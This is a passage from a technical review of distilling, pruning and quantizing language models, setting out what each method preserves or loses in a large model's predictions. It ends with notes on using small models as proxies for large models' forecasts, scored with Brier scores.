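| 3 billion | 2.16 | 2.31 | 2.20 |
| 10 billion | 1.97 | 2.27 | 2.15 |
| 30 billion | 1.83 | 2.26 | 2.17 |
| 100 billion | 1.70 | 2.25 | 2.20 |
| 1 trillion | 1.53 | 2.28 | 2.26 |

After 20 billion tokens, distillation from any teacher in the table larger than the student gives a lower loss than ordinary training. With the 10-billion-parameter teacher, the student reaches a loss that would take about 62 billion tokens of ordinary training. After 512 billion tokens, only that teacher still gives a lower loss than ordinary training, and its advantage of 0.01 nats is smaller than the formula's typical error of up to about 1%.

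With unlimited data, ordinary training would bring this student to a loss of 2.08. Busbridge and colleagues expected distillation to have the same limit, since the training method doesn't change which predictions a network of a given size can represent. Their formula gives this result for students of 100 million to 100 billion parameters, but only if each has the ideal teacher; with any other, the student's loss is higher. Distillation therefore gets a small model to its lowest possible loss sooner but doesn't reduce that loss. This conclusion rests on extrapolation, since no one can train on unlimited data, but distillation's shrinking advantage at 512 billion tokens is consistent with it.

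Distillation saves computation only if the teacher already exists or has other uses. If a developer would have to train a teacher just to produce one student, the formula predicts a lower loss from using the whole compute budget to train the student directly.

### When a better teacher produces a worse student

In the last column of the table, the student's loss falls until the teacher reaches 10 billion parameters and then rises. Researchers call this the capacity gap. In all of Busbridge and colleagues' comparisons, the KL divergence between teacher and student grew as the teacher improved. The student still gains from a better teacher until this divergence starts to grow faster than the teacher's predictions improve.

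The paper proves that this can happen in a much simpler system. Teacher and student each approximate a function by adding up fixed patterns, and each has a limit on the total size of its weights. A teacher with more patterns approximates the function better, but the limit forces it to give each pattern less weight. The student has only some of those patterns, and it copies the reduced weights the teacher gives them. This is a possible mechanism, though language models may fail for other reasons.

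Busbridge and colleagues compared the probabilities that a 198-million-parameter student and its teacher gave to their top choices. With large teachers, the student was most underconfident where the teacher was most confident. They suggest that the student had failed to learn unlikely outcomes, but a comparison of top choices can't test that directly. A simpler explanation is that the teacher had computed the answer and the student hadn't, as with *rose* or *fell* in the company report.

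In an earlier paper, *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) distilled GPT-2 and Pythia models of under 3 billion parameters and found that the best teacher was about 2.5 times the student's size. They then tested this rule on a 3-billion-parameter student, which scored 28.5% on the MMLU exam questions with a 7-billion-parameter teacher and 26.8% with a 13-billion-parameter one. Both scores are close to the 25% expected from guessing, but the difference was larger on a reading test, where the student scored 22.5 with the smaller teacher and 18.9 with the larger one.

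The factor of 2.5 is unlikely to be universal. Zhang and colleagues made each student by deleting parameters from its teacher. For a fixed student size, a larger teacher lost a larger share of its parameters, so the experiment does not separate the effect of the capacity gap from the damage caused by pruning. In the table above, where students were trained from scratch, the best teacher is 100 times the student's size after 20 billion training tokens and 10 times after 512 billion. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) similarly concludes that the gap depends on the student's training budget as well as on the two models' sizes.

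The loss curve is also fairly flat near its minimum. After 20 billion tokens, the formula's predicted losses for teachers of 10 billion to 1 trillion parameters differ by less than 0.03 nats. Choosing a teacher somewhat too large raises the loss only slightly, but a 1-billion-parameter student gains nothing from a trillion-parameter teacher that it couldn't gain from a much smaller one.

### Students that score well but don't match

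A student can benefit from distillation without becoming a faithful copy of its teacher. Stanton and colleagues gave teacher and student the same architecture, so that a perfect copy was possible. The two agreed on over 99% of test images when both were small networks trained to recognise handwritten digits. Agreement was far lower with a larger network and a harder set of photographs, even after the researchers added artificial images to the training set.

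When a student has the same architecture as its teacher, a lack of capacity can't explain why their predictions differ. Stanton and colleagues identified optimisation as a key reason, because the student failed to match the teacher even on the images used for distillation. They also found that extra data brought the student closer to its teacher but made it less accurate, because the student had been outperforming the teacher. When the teacher was a group of three networks, which was much more accurate than the student, agreement and accuracy rose together.

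Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, looked for the same pattern in language models by distilling Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models on 19 mathematics, common-sense and instruction-following tasks. Distillation raised mathematics results by about 10% for the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, but by only 0.2% for the 7-billion-parameter one. On two sets of simple arithmetic problems, small students matched a 14-billion-parameter teacher's final answer 89% and 94% of the time.

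The paper reports little or no positive correlation between a student's performance and its agreement with the teacher, and a correlation of −0.63 on one arithmetic test. Its conclusion that effective students depart from their teachers goes further than this evidence supports. The same analysis finds that "performance" falls as students get larger, which makes sense only if "performance" means improvement from distillation. Small students have the most room to improve, so differences in size could produce the negative correlation. High agreement on easy sums is weak evidence for the opposite conclusion, since two models that are usually right must usually agree.

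Ramesh and colleagues also compared the students' written reasoning with the teachers' by counting shared words and phrases. Distillation increased the overlap, but students with more overlap didn't perform better. Two models can word the same argument differently, so these counts don't establish that their reasoning differed. *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) argues that agreement on the next token is also a limited measure, because it is local and gives little information about whole answers.

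Matching a teacher imperfectly is still much better than not matching it at all. In *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026), a study of models that classify sprays of particles in physics experiments, distillation lowered the KL divergence between teacher and student for all 30 pairs, by more than half on average. At the extreme, a student of about 1,000 parameters was as far from its teacher with distillation as without it. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that students closer to their teachers gained more from distillation, although none matched a teacher completely.

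Some of the added agreement comes from the student copying the teacher's mistakes. In the physics study, an ordinary student did better than the teacher on some groups of cases, and distillation pulled it towards the teacher's errors. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) found a stronger effect in a tiny model that predicts Shakespeare one character at a time, where distillation increased agreement on wrong predictions much more than on right ones. Copying mistakes is desirable when the small model is meant to predict the large model's output, though it is a defect when accuracy is the goal. Separately trained models rarely share the same mistakes, as Li's test of obscure facts showed.

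### How unlikely outcomes get lost

The full distillation loss includes every token in the vocabulary, so storing the teacher's predictions takes a lot of space. Busbridge and colleagues used a vocabulary of 32,168 tokens, for which one prediction takes about 129 kilobytes. Predictions for 2 trillion tokens of text would take about 260 petabytes. Developers therefore often keep only the teacher's most likely tokens and rescale their probabilities to sum to 1.

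Keeping only the teacher's most likely tokens teaches the student that all other tokens are impossible. Keeping the top 128 tokens raised the student's loss by 0.11 nats, and keeping the smallest set that covered 90% of the probability raised it by 0.13. In the extreme case, the student learns only the teacher's top choice, so if the teacher gives *stove* 70%, the student's target is 100%. Students trained this way were overconfident, and more training made them worse.

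A simple fix is to train the student on the actual next token as well. Using the teacher's top 128 tokens, Busbridge and colleagues gave the distillation loss a weight of 0.7 and the ordinary next-token loss a weight of 0.3. The student's loss was then within 0.01 nats of that from full distillation. Real text contains some of the unlikely tokens that the shortened lists leave out, so training on it keeps the student from ruling them out. But such a small difference in loss doesn't show that the student's estimates of one-in-a-thousand outcomes are right.

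The direction of the KL divergence also matters. The usual loss minimises the divergence from teacher to student, which heavily penalises a student for giving an outcome far less probability than the teacher does. If the teacher gives an outcome 10% and the student gives it 0.01%, that outcome adds 0.69 nats. In the reverse divergence, which weights outcomes by the student's probabilities, it adds almost nothing. Busbridge and colleagues distilled a 1.82-billion-parameter teacher into a 546-million-parameter student both ways. The student's loss was 2.42 nats with the usual direction and 2.70 with the reverse.

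#### Learning from sampled text

Many developers have the teacher write text and then train the student on it as if it were ordinary text. This method needs no stored probabilities and works even if the teacher's developer keeps them secret. But an outcome that the teacher gives a one-in-a-thousand chance will appear only about once in a thousand samples, so the student needs a lot of text to learn its probability.

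Teachers also often generate text at a temperature below 1, which makes likely tokens even more likely. At 0.8, an answer to a yes-or-no question that had a probability of one in 1,000 drops to about one in 5,600. Sampling more text at the same temperature would not correct that error.

Cha and Cho (2025), in *Why Knowledge Distillation Works in Generative Models*, measured the effect with three sizes of SmolLM2, an open model family. They treated text from the 1.7-billion-parameter model as the truth and trained a 360-million-parameter teacher on 10 million samples of it. They then sampled text from the teacher at several temperatures to train 135-million-parameter students. They trained another student directly on the largest model's text.

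| Source of the student's training text | Largest model's loss on the student's text | Student's loss on the largest model's text |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model | 5.60 | 4.01 |
| Teacher, temperature 1.0 | 4.52 | 4.05 |
| Teacher, temperature 0.95 | 3.73 | 4.09 |
| Teacher, temperature 0.8 | 0.79 | 4.35 |

The middle column measures precision, or how likely the student's text is under the largest model. The last column measures coverage, or how well the student predicts everything the largest model might write. As the temperature fell, precision improved and coverage got worse. Cha and Cho argue that distilled models write well for their size because they concentrate on the most typical text and cover the rest poorly.

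The precision figures need some caution, because repetitive text also gets a low loss. A loss of 0.79 nats is about the same as choosing between two equally likely tokens at every step, and ordinary writing is far less predictable than that. The coverage figures are more relevant to a student meant to reproduce a large model's probabilities. At a temperature of 1, passing the text through a middle-sized teacher worsened coverage by only 0.03 nats, so most of the loss of coverage came from lowering the temperature.

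#### Giving unlikely tokens more weight

Even with the teacher's full probabilities, unlikely tokens have little influence on the student. Dasgupta, Cohn and Baldwin (2026), in *Don’t Ignore the Tail*, split the KL divergence into two parts to change this:

KL = KL over the top K tokens + α × KL over the rest

The first part treats all the remaining tokens as a single "other" option. The second compares how the two models divide probability among those tokens, and α is the total probability the teacher gives them. In the kettle example with K = 1, the first part is 0.082 nats. The second is 0.3 × 0.0095 = 0.003 nats, only 3% of the total, so learning how the teacher ranks *table* and *floor* would reduce the student's loss very little.

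Tail-aware distillation multiplies the second part by a constant and divides it by the average α over the passage. With the paper's preferred constant of 2 and an average α of 0.3, the second part in the kettle example rises to 0.019 nats, or 19% of the total. Matching the teacher exactly would still give the student the lowest possible loss, so the change affects only what the student learns first.

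Dasgupta and colleagues distilled several teachers with 1.8 to 9 billion parameters on about 2 billion tokens. With K = 10, a 1.2-billion-parameter student averaged 47.8% on eight benchmarks, compared with 45.6% for ordinary distillation. A 2-billion-parameter student of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 improved from 45.8% to 47.0%. The students' probabilities were also slightly better calibrated in the three pairs with calibration results, which covered the whole vocabulary.

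Students trained with the new loss even reached a lower ordinary KL divergence on unseen text than students trained directly on that divergence. This is possible because the students were far from fully trained, at one to six tokens per parameter. Since both losses have the same ideal solution, the advantage might shrink with longer training. The benchmarks don't test rare events, so the calibration results are the only evidence here that predictions of unlikely outcomes improved.

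### Grading what the student writes

A student that learns only from good text gets no practice in recovering from its own mistakes, which it has to do when it writes alone. On-policy distillation deals with this by having the student write the text. The teacher reads it and grades each token y with

reward = ln p(y) − ln q(y)

In the kettle example, the student gets a reward of +0.34 for writing *stove*, which the teacher gives a higher probability than the student does, and −0.69 for writing *floor*. The average reward over what the student writes is the negative of the reverse KL divergence, from student to teacher.

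In *Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 25 teacher-student pairs of Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The teachers had learned to solve mathematics problems through reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. The students then practised on the same problems, and the researchers recorded each student's best score on unseen ones.

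| Student | Smallest teacher, 0.5 billion | Largest teacher, 14 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 72.7% | 81.9% |
| 14 billion parameters | 77.7% | 87.3% |

Small students didn't benefit from the largest teachers. The 0.5-billion-parameter student reached 40.8% with a 3-billion-parameter teacher, 39.0% with a 7-billion one and 37.7% with a 14-billion one. Across all pairs, increasing the teacher's size helped only until it roughly matched the student's. When the teacher and student were the same size, the student's best score was within half a percentage point of the score reinforcement learning achieved directly.

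Every student larger than its teacher outscored it. The 0.5-billion-parameter teacher solved only about 40% of the problems, but a 14-billion-parameter student trained on its grades reached 77.7%. The teacher can't have supplied the ability to solve problems it couldn't solve, so its grades probably reinforced abilities the student already had. On-policy distillation is therefore better evidence about drawing out a student's reasoning than about fitting a large model's knowledge into a small one.

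Bao and colleagues fitted a formula for the share of problems a student still gets wrong at its best:

error = 0.97 × N_S^(−0.30) × N_T^0.27 × (teacher's error)^0.95

N_S and N_T are the student's and teacher's sizes in billions of parameters, and the formula treats any teacher larger than the student as being the student's size. Doubling the student's size cuts its error by about 19%. If two teachers have the same score but one is twice as large, the larger one leaves the student with about 21% more errors. In the main experiment, larger teachers always had better scores, so the researchers couldn't separate the effects of size and score. They added results from a second experiment, in which some teachers had themselves been trained by on-policy distillation and scored lower than their size would predict. The formula predicted results for the largest models to within one percentage point,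 but it is based on single runs on mathematics problems in one model family.

Late in some training runs, the student also got worse at solving problems even as it matched the teacher more closely on text the student wrote. Its accuracy peaked and then fell, while its reward from the teacher kept rising.

This method is poorly suited to capturing the large model's probabilities for unlikely outcomes. The teacher scores only what the student generates, so it gives no feedback on options the student never produces. The reverse divergence also barely penalises the student for leaving options out.

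### How much of the teacher's advantage reaches the student

Few studies report what fraction of a teacher's advantage survives distillation. An exception is Ding, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rec-Distill*, which describes recommendation systems at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. These models predict what a user will click on, watch or buy. The paper defines

transferability = (distilled student − ordinary student) / (teacher − ordinary student)

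Each term is a model's score on AUC, the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

| Service | Teacher's size relative to student's | Teacher's gain in AUC | Distilled student's gain | Transferability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping advertisements | 7 times | 0.69% | 0.44% | 64% |
| Recommendations in several apps | 34 times | 0.57% | 0.26% | 45% |
| TikTok live streams | 5 times | 0.74% | 0.37% | 50% |

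With a 7-billion-parameter teacher, transferability was 73% for a student of 1 billion parameters, 65% for one of 376 million and 48% for one of 184 million. Switching to a 24-billion-parameter teacher lowered the figure for the 1-billion-parameter student to 65%. That student can capture a smaller share of its teacher's advantage and still gain from the switch, if the larger teacher's advantage is more than 12% greater than the smaller teacher's.

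These teachers and students differ in more than size. For shopping advertisements, the teacher received a user's last 20,000 actions, while the student received only 5,000, and the teacher also trained on more data. Some of the missing 36% may depend on information that the student never receives. The student also needed real outcomes to train on. When Ding and colleagues trained a simpler version only on the teacher's predictions, its gain was 0.03%, compared with 0.44% for the full system. AUC depends only on how a model ranks cases, so these figures don't measure whether the student's probabilities match the teacher's.

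Busbridge and colleagues' formula gives a comparable share for language models, measured by loss. After training on 20 billion tokens, a 1-billion-parameter student recovers 32% of a 3-billion-parameter teacher's advantage, 25% of a 10-billion-parameter teacher's and 11% of a trillion-parameter teacher's. After 512 billion tokens, the share for the 10-billion-parameter teacher drops to about 5%. By then, ordinary training has taught the student most of what the teacher could have helped it learn, and most of the teacher's remaining advantage is beyond a model of the student's size.

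## What pruning and quantization remove from a large model

Pruning and quantization start from the large model, so any change in its predictions comes from the compression, not from different training data or a different random seed. Researchers can compress a model in steps and record which abilities fail first.

Pruning sets some of the model's weights (the parameters that multiply its internal signals) to zero, or removes whole layers. The simplest method removes the weights closest to zero. Newer methods run a small sample of text, called calibration data, through the model and remove the weights that least affect each layer's output on that sample.

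Quantization rounds the weights. A common method divides them into groups of about 128 and sets each group's rounding step by its largest weight. Suppose a group's largest weight is 0.70, and the group also contains 0.12 and −0.31. With 4 bits, the allowed values are multiples of 0.1 from −0.7 to 0.7, so the three weights become 0.7, 0.1 and −0.3. With 2 bits, the only allowed values are −0.7, 0 and 0.7, so 0.12 and −0.31 both become zero. Smaller groups reduce the rounding error because each large weight makes the rounding coarser for fewer other weights.

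### Where compressed image classifiers disagree

The claim that compression harms a narrow subset of cases goes back to Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* They trained 30 image classifiers at each of several pruning levels. For every test image, they compared the most common label among the 30 pruned networks with the most common label among 30 unpruned ones, and called the image a "pruning identified exemplar" if the two differed. The table gives their results for ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories of photographs.

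| Compression | Accuracy | Categories affected unevenly | Pruning identified exemplars |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | | |
| 30% of weights removed | 76.5% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% removed | 75.9% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% removed | 75.0% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% removed | 72.6% | 637 | 5,136 |
| 16-bit numbers | 76.7% | 58 | 2,019 |
| 8-bit numbers | 76.5% | 119 | 2,093 |

Removing 90% of the weights lowered accuracy by 4 points but changed the usual label on 10% of the images. The results for mild compression are less convincing. At the study's 5% significance level, chance alone would make about 50 of 1,000 categories appear affected. Switching to 16-bit numbers, which barely alters a network, changed the usual label on more images than removing 30% of the weights did. Some of the smaller counts may therefore reflect chance differences between sets of networks.

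The exemplars were hard even for unpruned networks, which classified only 40% of them correctly. In a study with 85 people, 59% of the exemplars showed several objects, compared with 40% of other images. About 44% of the exemplars required a choice between similar categories, such as rock crab and fiddler crab, compared with 9% of other images. The official label was wrong or inadequate for 20% of the exemplars and 9% of other images.

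Hooker and colleagues concluded that compression hurts predictions on infrequent cases, but an ambiguous or mislabelled photograph isn't necessarily rare. *A Tale Of Two Long Tails* (D'souza, Nussbaum and colleagues, 2021) separated rare examples from mislabelled ones by building image collections with known amounts of each. After ordinary training, the network gave both kinds similarly low probabilities. When the researchers added flipped and cropped copies of the images, the network learned the rare examples much faster than the mislabelled ones. A changed prediction may mean that compression removed something useful if the example is rare, but not if it is mislabelled.

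### Answers that change while accuracy holds

*Accuracy is Not All You Need* found a similar pattern in language models. Six quantization schemes changed accuracy by at most about 2 points on seven tests, yet up to 13.6% of answers flipped from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

The gains and losses nearly cancel because compression mostly changes answers where the model's top two options were almost tied, and wrong answers are more often near-ties. On four-option exam questions, one 4-bit scheme changed 5.0% of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2's right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones. If the model had originally answered 600 of 1,000 questions correctly, it would lose 30 right answers and change 53 wrong ones. If a third of those 53 changed to the right option, it would gain 18. Accuracy would then fall by only 1.2 points, although 48 answers had switched between right and wrong.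 The 18 gains would be mostly luck, since rounding the model's weights adds no knowledge.

Total variation distance, which predicted how often draft models' top choices differed from a larger model's, also predicts how often compression changes a model's top choice. Across Felicio's 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 models, the median ratio of the share of top choices that changed to the total variation distance was 1.05. Simple rounding to 4 bits produced a median KL divergence of 0.108 nats from the original model. At 2 bits, 94% to 100% of top choices changed.

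Small divergences from the original model do little harm to test scores. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) added noise to six models and found that accuracy held while the KL divergence stayed below 0.01 nats. Above that, accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the divergence. By Pinsker's inequality, a KL divergence of 0.01 nats limits the total variation distance to about 7%. But KL divergence doesn't show whether the changed answers are better or worse, so *Displacement Is Not Direction* (2026) counts gains and losses separately.

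### Stored facts fail before use of the prompt

In *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023) pruned four OPT and LLaMA models with 13 to 33 billion parameters. They compared the pruned models' accuracy on questions that a model must answer from memory and on tasks whose answers depend on text in the prompt. The table shows how many weights they could remove before average accuracy fell by more than 5% of its original value.

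| Task | Weights removed |
|---|---|
| Trivia questions, from memory | 30% |
| Questions about well-documented facts, from memory | 40% |
| Trivia questions, with a relevant passage | 50% |
| Search-engine questions, with a relevant passage | 60% |
| Questions with a passage that contradicts the real answer | 70% |
| Learning a simple rule from 32 examples in the prompt | 60–70% |

Jin and colleagues suggest that each independent fact needs its own storage, while one compact procedure for using the prompt can serve many tasks. The biography experiments support the first part of this explanation, because capacity grew in proportion to the number of parameters. Jin and colleagues also found that in a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model, pruning the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, harmed recall more than pruning the attention layers, which carry information between tokens.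 This suggests that facts are stored more in the feed-forward layers. Pruning either kind of layer harmed learning from examples in the prompt about equally.

### Which facts go first

The evidence on rare facts conflicts. Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026), in *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, found that rare facts are the most fragile. They rounded activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text, to 4 bits in four models with up to about 4 billion parameters. At the best settings, perplexity rose by 6% to 16%, raising loss by 0.06 to 0.15 nats, while accuracy on questions answered from memory fell by 10% to 23%.

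A fact counted as more obscure the fewer of the other three models got it right. Each model lost 43% to 51% of the right answers that no other model had given. Of the right answers that all the others had also given, three models lost only 6% to 9%, and the smallest lost 19%. Lucky guesses could produce this pattern, because a guess is easily lost, but a large difference remained among answers in which the original model had been equally confident.

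Random noise of the same size removed the same kinds of facts, so which facts are fragile doesn't depend on how the rounding works. But the amount lost did differ. On a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, noise removed 506 of the 777 answers the model had known and rounding removed 227, even though the two gave nearly the same perplexity.

Heavy quantization also damages knowledge of rare words, at least in small models. Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak (2026), in *Saying, Not Knowing*, tested 27 quantized models on 429 rare English words. The most common 4-bit format caused no significant loss in any model of 1 billion parameters or more. At the lowest setting, usually about 2.6 bits per weight, models with fewer than 2 billion parameters lost 20% to 67% of their correct definitions, while most models above 3 billion kept nearly all of theirs. The eight smallest models all lost more on rare words than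 on common ones, and the difference was statistically significant in six.

After compression, the small models could still write sentences containing words they could no longer define. One 1-billion-parameter model correctly defined *dirge* as a mournful song before compression. Afterwards it gave no valid definition but wrote "We decided to take a dirge through Europe". Perplexity was a poor measure of this damage. It rose by 45% in one compressed model and 48% in another, but the first lost 3.6% of its definitions and the second lost 43.6%.

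Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026), in *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, reached a different conclusion after applying 11 compression methods to three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters. On PopQA, a test that records how popular each question's subject is, compressed models kept a larger share of their accuracy on obscure subjects than on famous ones. The differences were small with 4-bit weights, but when pruning removed half the weights in a fixed pattern, the share of accuracy kept on obscure subjects was 23 to 40 percentage points higher than the share kept overall.

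One possible reason is that many right answers about obscure subjects are guesses, such as a person's country inferred from their name. Suppose a model correctly guesses 10% of answers about both obscure and famous subjects, and also knows 5% of the obscure answers and 35% of the famous ones. If compression erases 60% of the obscure facts and 40% of the famous ones, accuracy falls from 15% to 12% on obscure subjects and from 45% to 31% on famous ones. The model keeps 80% of its accuracy on obscure subjects and 69% on famous ones, even though it lost a larger share of the obscure facts it knew. Famous subjects also have little-known facts, as Li's test showed. Wu and colleagues found a less consistent order on their second test, so the PopQA result is weak evidence that rare facts survive compression better.

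Their results on confidence matter for anyone who uses the model's probabilities. Under mild to moderate compression, the median confidence in answers that had become wrong was still about 0.4 to 0.6. Under severe compression, the usual measure of calibration, the average difference between confidence and accuracy, often improved, mainly because confidence and accuracy had both fallen almost to zero.

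### Languages other than English

Several studies find larger losses in languages that are less common in the training data. Thomas (2026), in *Language-Conditional Dequantization*, stored models with fewer than 4 billion parameters at 3 bits per weight and found that perplexity rose two to four times as much in other languages as in English. Small corrections for each language recovered 70% to 83% of the perplexity loss in languages with non-Latin scripts, but only 17% to 28% of the lost accuracy on exam questions.

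One cause may be the final layer, which scores every token. *Estimating Silenced Tokens in Quantized LLMs* (2026) found that rounding this layer to 8 bits prevented some tokens from being the model's top choice in any context. In Qwen's multilingual vocabulary, only 266 of the 3,827 affected tokens that represent natural language were in Latin script, while 964 were Korean. Tokens that are rare in training have similar parameters, so rounding can more easily make one always score lower than another.

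Standard tests can understate such losses. Singh and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Marchisio and colleagues in which compression lowered a model's scores on automatic Japanese tests by 1.7%, while human judges found a 16% drop on realistic prompts. Tests can also exaggerate the loss of knowledge. In *The Multilingual Quantization Tax* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model scored 3.6% on exam questions in Hindi and Yoruba, well below the 10% expected from guessing, which suggests that it often failed to give a valid answer.

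Compression doesn't always harm other languages more than English. *English K_Quantization of LLMs Does Not Disproportionately Diminish Multilingual Performance* (2025) reports no disproportionate harm from a common family of formats, even with English calibration text. In *Calibrating Beyond English* (2026), however, calibration text in other languages or a mixture of languages lowered perplexity by up to 3.52 compared with English text alone. Some of the apparent weakness in how a model stores a language can therefore come from the calibration text.

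### How the method changes the order

Under extreme quantization, reasoning can fail before recall. In *Task-Stratified Knowledge Scaling Laws for Post-Training Quantized Large Language Models*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested 293 quantized versions of Qwen3 and Llama 3 models. At 2 bits, Qwen3 models with fewer than 2 billion parameters failed at everything. Models with 4 billion or more could still recall facts if the rounding groups were small and the calibration sample was large enough, but their multi-step reasoning failed in every setting.

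This is compatible with the findings of Jin and colleagues, who tested use of the prompt but not long chains of reasoning. A small error at any step can spoil a long solution. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* likewise found that 12% to 30% of answers to school mathematics problems flipped, compared with 2% to 4% for trivia. At 3 bits and above, the difference is less clear. Zhou and colleagues found reasoning about 40% more sensitive than recall to the number of bits in Qwen3, but only about 3% more sensitive in Llama 3.

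Which knowledge survives also depends on how a method chooses what to discard. Some methods keep only the directions along which a model's internal values vary most. According to *Beyond Variance* (2026), this discards directions that hold specific facts but show little variation, and a rule that also accounts for each direction's effect on the model's loss preserves more of them. Low precision can also impair training. *What the Loss Curve Misses* (2026) found that training in 4-bit precision slows the learning of rare facts, with little sign of it in the average loss.

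### A compressed large model or a small one

For a fixed amount of memory, rounding weights usually does less damage than deleting them. In a comparison cited by Singh and colleagues, which covered six models of 0.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 reduced accuracy by at most 5.6%. Deleting 75% of the weights, which removes the same share of bits, reduced it by up to 48%.

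A quantized model can also match a smaller model trained at full precision. Sathyanarayanan and Xu's results allow this comparison within the Qwen3 family, using a 4-bit version with both weights and activations rounded.

| | Qwen3, 4 billion, 16-bit | Qwen3, 4 billion, 4-bit | Qwen3, 1.7 billion, 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate memory for parameters | 8 GB | under 3 GB | 3.4 GB |
| Trivia, from memory | 47.3% | 38.5% | 35.5% |
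| Search-engine questions, from memory | 22.4% | 15.4% | 14.4% |
| Reading passages that require calculation | 31.8 | 32.7 | 17.9 |
| Questions on long documents | 34.3 | 27.6 | 29.7 |
| Perplexity | 7.90 | 8.90 | 9.39 |

The compressed model takes up less memory than the small one. The two score about the same on recall questions, where they differ by 1 to 3 points, within the margin of error for 1,000 questions. The compressed model does much better on reading passages that require calculation and slightly worse on long documents. Compression removed most of the larger model's advantage in recall but little of its advantage on the passages.

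Jin and colleagues also compared separately trained OPT models. On questions answered from memory, the 13-billion-parameter model's accuracy was more than 5% lower than the 30-billion-parameter model's. When the prompt contained the answer, even a 6.7-billion-parameter model did nearly as well as the 30-billion one. As with pruning, recall declined before the ability to use information in the prompt. But OPT has no model between 13 and 30 billion parameters, so this comparison can't confirm that recall starts to fall at a 30% reduction.

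Developers can also retrain a model after pruning it. NVIDIA made its Minitron models by pruning a 15-billion-parameter model to 8 billion and 4 billion parameters, then distilling the original into the pruned copies. Because retraining can restore abilities that pruning damaged, tests of the finished model can't isolate what pruning removed.

These reductions are small compared with the thousandfold difference between a trillion-parameter model and a 1-billion-parameter one. Storing 16-bit weights in 2.6 bits shrinks a model about sixfold, and deleting 70% of its weights shrinks it about threefold. Even if the two methods could be combined without further harm, the model would be only about 20 times smaller. Compressing a trillion-parameter model into the 2 GB that a 1-billion-parameter model occupies at 16 bits would leave 0.016 bits per original parameter, and many models already fail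 at 2 bits.

The order in which skills are lost may also differ at that scale. Training a small model from scratch favours common, simple skills, while pruning and quantization damage skills already stored across a larger network's parameters. Even a common skill can therefore fail early if it is stored in a way that pruning or quantization easily disrupts.

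## Small models as substitutes for a large model's forecasts and ratings

A small model could replace a large one for forecasting whether a ceasefire will hold, or for rating an essay, if the two gave the same answers. Loss and next-token agreement are only indirect evidence that they would. Token probabilities describe what text is likely to come next, and a sentence can be likely because people often write it, whether or not it is true. Testing a small model as a proxy for a large model's beliefs therefore requires first deciding which of the large model's outputs count as beliefs.

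### Three ways to read off a belief

Suppose a user asks a large model whether a ceasefire will last until the end of the month. If the user asks for a probability, the model might write 60%. If the model can answer only *yes* or *no*, the probability of the *yes* token might be 95%, because *yes* is the better one-word answer for an event that is 60% likely. If the model first reasons for several pages, it might end at 45% in one run and 70% in the next. After that reasoning, the *yes* token's probability may be close to 0 or 1, because the reasoning already contains the conclusion.

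*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that token probabilities tend to be overconfident when used directly as a measure of confidence. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) measured how well the probabilities Qwen3 stated in its biology forecasts separated the cases that came true from the rest. They scored 0.036 with reasoning and 0.021 without, while a trained classifier scored 0.080. Part of the gap may arise because models state round numbers, which would also make their stated probabilities a poor guide to one-in-a-thousand events.

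A stated probability also depends on what the last stage of training rewarded. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to answer questions about future events and give the probability that its answer was right. When the reward depended only on how accurate the probability was, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time. An extra reward for right answers cut this to about 4%, although both versions started with the same knowledge. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) trained one base model with several scoring rules, all of which reward honest probabilities. The models still differed in accuracy and calibration on 965 questions.

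A model's forecast can even depend on how the question is worded. After training, Chandak and colleagues' model was more consistent on average across ten logical checks, but the probabilities it gave for an event and its negation contradicted each other more than before.

The target for a proxy therefore has to specify the prompt, the amount of reasoning and the documents the large model can read. It should usually be an average over several runs, because no proxy can predict the random variation in a single run. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, ran each forecasting model three times per question because random sampling, differences in retrieved documents and small irregularities in computation all change the answer.

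### Brier scores

Most forecasting studies ask for a stated probability and grade it with the Brier score:

Brier score = (p − y)²

Here p is the forecast, and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Researchers average the score over many questions, and a lower average is better. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

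If an event's true probability is p, forecasting q rather than p adds (q − p)² to the expected Brier score. The difference between two models' Brier scores is therefore guaranteed to equal the average squared difference between their forecasts only if the better model's forecasts equal the true probabilities. The same caution applied to the loss gap and KL divergence. Suppose two events both happen, and one model gave them probabilities of 80% and 50% while another gave them 50% and 80%. Both models score 0.145, although their forecasts differ by 30 percentage points on each event.

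### Small models trained on resolved questions

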